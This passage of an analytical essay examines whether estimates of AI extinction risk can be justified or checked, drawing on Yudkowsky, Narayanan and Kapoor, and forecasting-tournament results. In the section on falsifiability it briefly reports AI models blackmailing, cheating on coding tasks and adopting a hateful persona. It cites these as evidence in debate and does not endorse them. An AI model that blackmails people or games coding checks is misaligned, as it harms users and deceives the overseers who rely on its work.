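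The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed. There is no record of past cases to estimate it from, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. For the actual collider, they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They then ask what argument could show that it is that low. Most of Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to this use of numbers, because people only have to judge whether the figure is above or below a limit, without pretending to know it.

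Yudkowsky admitted that his views on the collider were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than switching on the collider. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He didn't know how to fix this, and he refused to change either view just to make them match.

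A commenter showed that the two views could make his preferences circular. Suppose somebody picks at random from a million statements that he considers as secure as the collider's safety, and destroys the world if the chosen one is false. He expects more than one of the million to be false, so he should prefer the lottery machine to the random pick. But he would also rather stake the world on any one of those statements than on the machine. If he makes that swap for each statement in turn, he ends up with the random pick he had rejected.

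### Refusing a number but not a comparison

The 2006 and 2008 texts conflict less than they seem to. The conversation about apples was mainly about choices, which imply odds even when nobody states them, and the later essay was about whether stating those odds helps. In 2008 Yudkowsky still held that a person whose choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities can end up accepting bets that lose money whatever happens. He recommended a vague feeling of uncertainty over an invented figure, and someone with only a vague feeling can still judge one thing more likely than another.

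This suggests that people may refuse to give a number but not a comparison, which is enough for many decisions. The homeowner who can pay $5 for full cover against a $100 repair needs to know only whether the chance of the repair is above 5%. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pause in AI development would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would do a fiftieth as much harm as the catastrophe. The pause is then worth it if the risk is above 2%, so people who put the risk at 10% and at 60% have no reason to argue about whether to pause.

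The rule is still a little too strong. If Keynes was right that some probabilities can't be compared, a person who takes the umbrella on a whim hasn't judged that rain is likely. And Yudkowsky's trouble with the collider came from his comparisons, so people who avoid numbers can still be inconsistent. But someone who ignores AI risk because "nobody knows" is acting as if the risk were too small to be worth acting on, and ignorance gives them no reason to think so.

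The mathematician Timothy Gowers, by contrast, didn't need an estimate of the risk to decide to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined because he didn't really know how worried he ought to be, and with the stakes so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He did use a number for the benefit, saying that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The 0.1% figure has the same weakness as the collider figures, since nothing shows that their work would achieve that much rather than a thousandth of it.

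*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) goes further and argues that people who can't avoid a choice must use rough and disputed probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

### The case for made-up numbers

Hanson disagreed with the rule "Numbers should come from numbers" in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that most reasoning about society doesn't start from numbers, so the rule would stop him from quantifying most of what he thought about. He recommended picking a number out of the air and revising it as soon as it didn't fit with other numbers. He warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure.

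Scott Alexander has defended made-up statistics at more length. He describes a student who refused to guess the chance that a computer would break down in the next month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answers that people can still learn from a guess of 5% that computers rarely break, and that the guess is better than nothing even if the true figure is 20%.

His stronger argument is that arithmetic on rough numbers can beat an expert's intuition. In a well-known problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors think a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer, but the right answer is 7.8%, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease was and guessed 3% would calculate about 20%, which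 is still wrong but much closer than the intuitive answer.

That doctor has to make up only one input, though, and knows how to combine it with two measured ones. For AI risk, people have to make up most of the inputs and argue about how to combine them. A reader of Alexander's post asked that anyone who makes up numbers also try other values to see whether the conclusion changes. The mammogram calculation passes that test, but the collider calculation fails because changing each of its two guesses by a factor of ten changes the answer by a factor of a hundred.

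Alexander has since applied his defence to AI. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he points out that "unlikely" could describe a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and that people might want to act differently in each case. He denies that giving a number means claiming expertise. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, although we know much more about the fair one. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. He gave a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

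People often don't ask where a number came from. When Hubinger put the risk above 10% in September 2026, Shendruk complained that the figure sounded scientific and lent authority to a wild claim. Gold wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most non-technical people who hear 10% from a safety researcher at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar complaint. Yudkowsky made the same objection to the collider figures in 2008, so this objection to p(doom) doesn't depend on thinking the danger is small.

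### Yudkowsky on p(doom)

Yudkowsky has not always followed his own advice against giving numbers. In a September 2025 New York Times profile, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter recalls that Yudkowsky told him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. By the time of the profile, Yudkowsky was objecting that people traded probabilities of everybody dying as they had once traded astrological signs, and he told them to "stop making up these numbers."

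Yudkowsky gave his reasons for not using p(doom) in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces on LessWrong. He argues that the risk depends on what people do, so a single figure is of little use unless it specifies an action. People with the same figure may also have completely different ideas of how AI works. He doesn't force his own intuitions into numbers because doing so may distort them, and he says most people have no training in calibration that would make their figures meaningful. He also thinks the number has become a badge of identity. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

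One reader supported him by comparing p(doom) to an average. Two people who both report an average of seven will think they agree, even if they averaged entirely different numbers. Other readers found his replacement question no better. Any policy leaves some chance of extinction, so one asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. This is a serious problem, because nobody can say which policy is enough without saying how much risk is acceptable.

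Yudkowsky also denies that his best-known statement of despair contained an estimate. In a post on 1 April 2022, he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. He later said that the post was about improving the odds of survival, whatever they were, and that he never tried to give an absolute number in it. That fits his 2008 advice, because you can know that an action improves the odds without knowing what they are.

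Other people still supply the number for Yudkowsky. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts him at roughly 95–100%. Such estimates are hard to avoid because the title of his book says that everyone dies. *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that the figure is of little use between people who already know the arguments, but holds that outsiders who ask how likely AI is to kill everyone should get an honest answer. For them, the book's title is less clear than a number would be, because someone who put the risk at 90% could have chosen that title as easily as someone who put it at 99.5%, even though the chance of survival is twenty times higher at 90%.

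## Can anyone's estimate of AI risk be checked?

The strongest case against using estimates of AI extinction risk is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in July 2024 on their blog, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, and that none of these is available for AI extinction risk. They also distrust the estimates because nobody would be left to check them if AI killed everyone.

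### No past cases and no theory

Most risk estimates start from a reference class. Insurers look at past accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess that choosing different data might change the result by 20%, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country ever had, but forecasters could still look at how often negotiations fail or countries withdraw from agreements. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

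Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation either, but scientists have a theory they can use to estimate the risk. They can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some people have estimated how much computing a human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct figure would not show whether people could control the AI.

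That leaves judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) put it close to zero. The two figures differ by at least a factor of 100, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' reasons were mostly speculation, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

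None of this is the fallacy of gray. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", and they largely agree that unique events can have probabilities. They would also take forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard test), seriously if the forecaster had predicted earlier milestones well. They object only to using extinction estimates in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, must justify this with reasons those people can examine rather than with a forecaster's hunch.

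### Do Narayanan and Kapoor keep to their own limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor have more trouble when they recommend policies. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. This is a forecast about the same event that they say nobody can forecast reliably. They could be right about the direction without knowing the size of the risk, but they need a reason, and they left that argument to a later essay. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

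Narayanan and Kapoor also use the numbers when it suits them. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would call techno-optimist. That implies a figure of about 0.015%, which is very precise for a quantity they say nobody can estimate.

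They list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, but none for why forecasters might underestimate it. They explain in a footnote that people use high estimates to justify restricting freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those estimates. This rule is defensible for deciding who has to justify a law, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk, because anyone who corrects only overestimates will tend to end up with a figure that is too low. The rule also treats building AI as a freedom and restricting it as an imposition, but people who never agreed to bear the risk could see building AI as the imposition.

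A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who reject numerical forecasts still make forecasts in words. "Negligible" is a vague forecast. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases like "highly unlikely" meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor had written only that policies should help "even if the risk is negligible", not that it was negligible. But the reply does apply to their claim that restrictions would increase the risk, since they don't say by how much.

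An example in the reply shows, partly by accident, that putting numbers on estimates lets people check whether they are consistent. One person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. The first person's figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand already makes the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times their starting figure. Nobody could have spotted this if the two people had said only "negligible" and "worrying". But consistent estimates can still be wrong, so this check doesn't supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

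### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't support an estimate of a rare disaster. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for a one in a million event. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

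The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one in a hundred of the total. If ε is G's minimum probability (0.01), F's average advantage on those events is roughly ε by the logarithmic score and ε² by the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is about ε² and ε³. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so an average of N scores is typically off by √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes detectable when N is around 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) for the Brier score.

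They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on F and G forecasting different events and so having separate luck. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule.

Looking at the rare events separately is easier still. If 10,000 events each have a true probability of 0.5%, about 50 of them will happen, with a standard deviation of about 7. G gave each event a 1% probability and so expects 100, which is about seven standard deviations too many.

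Nobody can run this check on extinction, because there is no reference class of 10,000 similar cases. You could test whether a forecaster exaggerates other rare dangers, such as dam failures, but you would have to assume that the habit carries over to AI. The two-forecaster calculation adds little to the objection that the reference class is missing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the range because the logarithmic score penalizes estimates that are too low so heavily. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The best answer under the rule is the average, about 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. If those are the forecaster's real doubts, 0.34% is their probability and the right figure for cost-benefit analysis, so the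 rule hasn't inflated the estimate.

### What the tournament has shown so far

The 2022 estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they first made forecasts alone, then joined groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they sometimes rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

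In the forecasting tournament reported in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Their beliefs hardly converged during the tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the same institute's later attempt to resolve the disagreement, with 22 participants. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

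By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
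| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. These four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have gotten all four wrong.

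Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue.

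Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts of AI risk would help, since forecasters might share biases. The results on the AI questions partly support that doubt, because averaging can't remove an error that both groups make in the same direction.

The institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term scores and how worried they were about the long term. The next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

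Later evidence about the speed of AI progress is similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among their failures and calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers improved their forecasts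 in the experiment's second year, while superforecasters continued to expect too little progress.

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The question wasn't about extinction, and nobody can score the answers yet.

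Forecasts of benchmark scores bear mainly on whether someone will build sufficiently powerful AI, and much less on whether disaster would follow, so these results don't vindicate the people who fear extinction. A superforecaster could have arrived at 0.38% by giving such AI about a 25% chance of being built, and disaster a 1.5% chance if it was. Learning that the AI was certain to be built would then raise the total only to 1.5%, half the experts' median.

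### Yudkowsky's record

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the superforecasters' 2.3% to show how often AI progress surprises people. Yudkowsky's own forecasts have been wrong because he expected progress too soon. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed some of them in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

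In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement whose new insights let them build an AI that could reprogram itself and quickly become far more powerful. Garfinkel points out that progress has instead taken huge amounts of data and computing, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson hadn't foreseen modern AI either.

Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time. He said that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. The examples also test Yudkowsky's predictions about when technology would arrive more than his predictions about how dangerous it would be, because the nanotechnology he feared never arrived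 and nobody could find out whether it would have killed everyone.

Another AI safety researcher objected that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that people without such a record have mostly avoided big claims. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but preferred to correct for that and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker's probabilities aren't necessarily accurate, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

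Another commenter gave the example of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, which does long-term good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the risk from AI is 99.99%, that work is worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be without the AI risk, but if the risk is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value. So someone dividing money between the two dangers needs to know roughly how high the AI risk is, not just that it is high.

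### Could any result count against him?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives critics nothing to check. The three run the AI company Mechanize and say its critics have told them their work will destroy the world. They ask what the book's theory predicts about the AI people already use. They don't ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They argue that the theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about AI that doesn't exist yet.

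Yudkowsky and Soares do say that some existing behaviour fits their theory that training gives AI alien drives. Their supplement lists a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies trained the AI to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, you could suspect that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

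The first part of this criticism is persuasive. An observation supports a theory only if the theory made it more likely than the alternatives did. Cheating and blackmail by AI models count against the idea that making AI nice is easy, but they don't show that AI has alien drives, because a model could have learned these behaviors from human writing.

The cookie comparison is weaker. People trust the colleague because office workers often share food and almost never poison anyone, but nobody has a similar record for AI that could overpower humanity. Barnett and colleagues rely instead on the record of weaker systems, which have become easier to control as companies found problems and fixed them. They expect AI to gain power gradually enough for this to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered that dragons could turn on their keepers once grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett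 and colleagues reply that a made-up animal can't settle the matter. The two sides again disagree about whether past cases resemble AI that could overpower humanity.

Some people who worry about AI risk make predictions that others can check. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. They had predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas the superforecasters had predicted slower progress. Both errors were about the speed of progress, so neither shows whether a superintelligent AI would kill anyone.

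Kapoor and Narayanan now concentrate on things they can measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and more effort to make society resilient. This fits their 2024 advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. They are also testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning if AI starts to improve itself. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.
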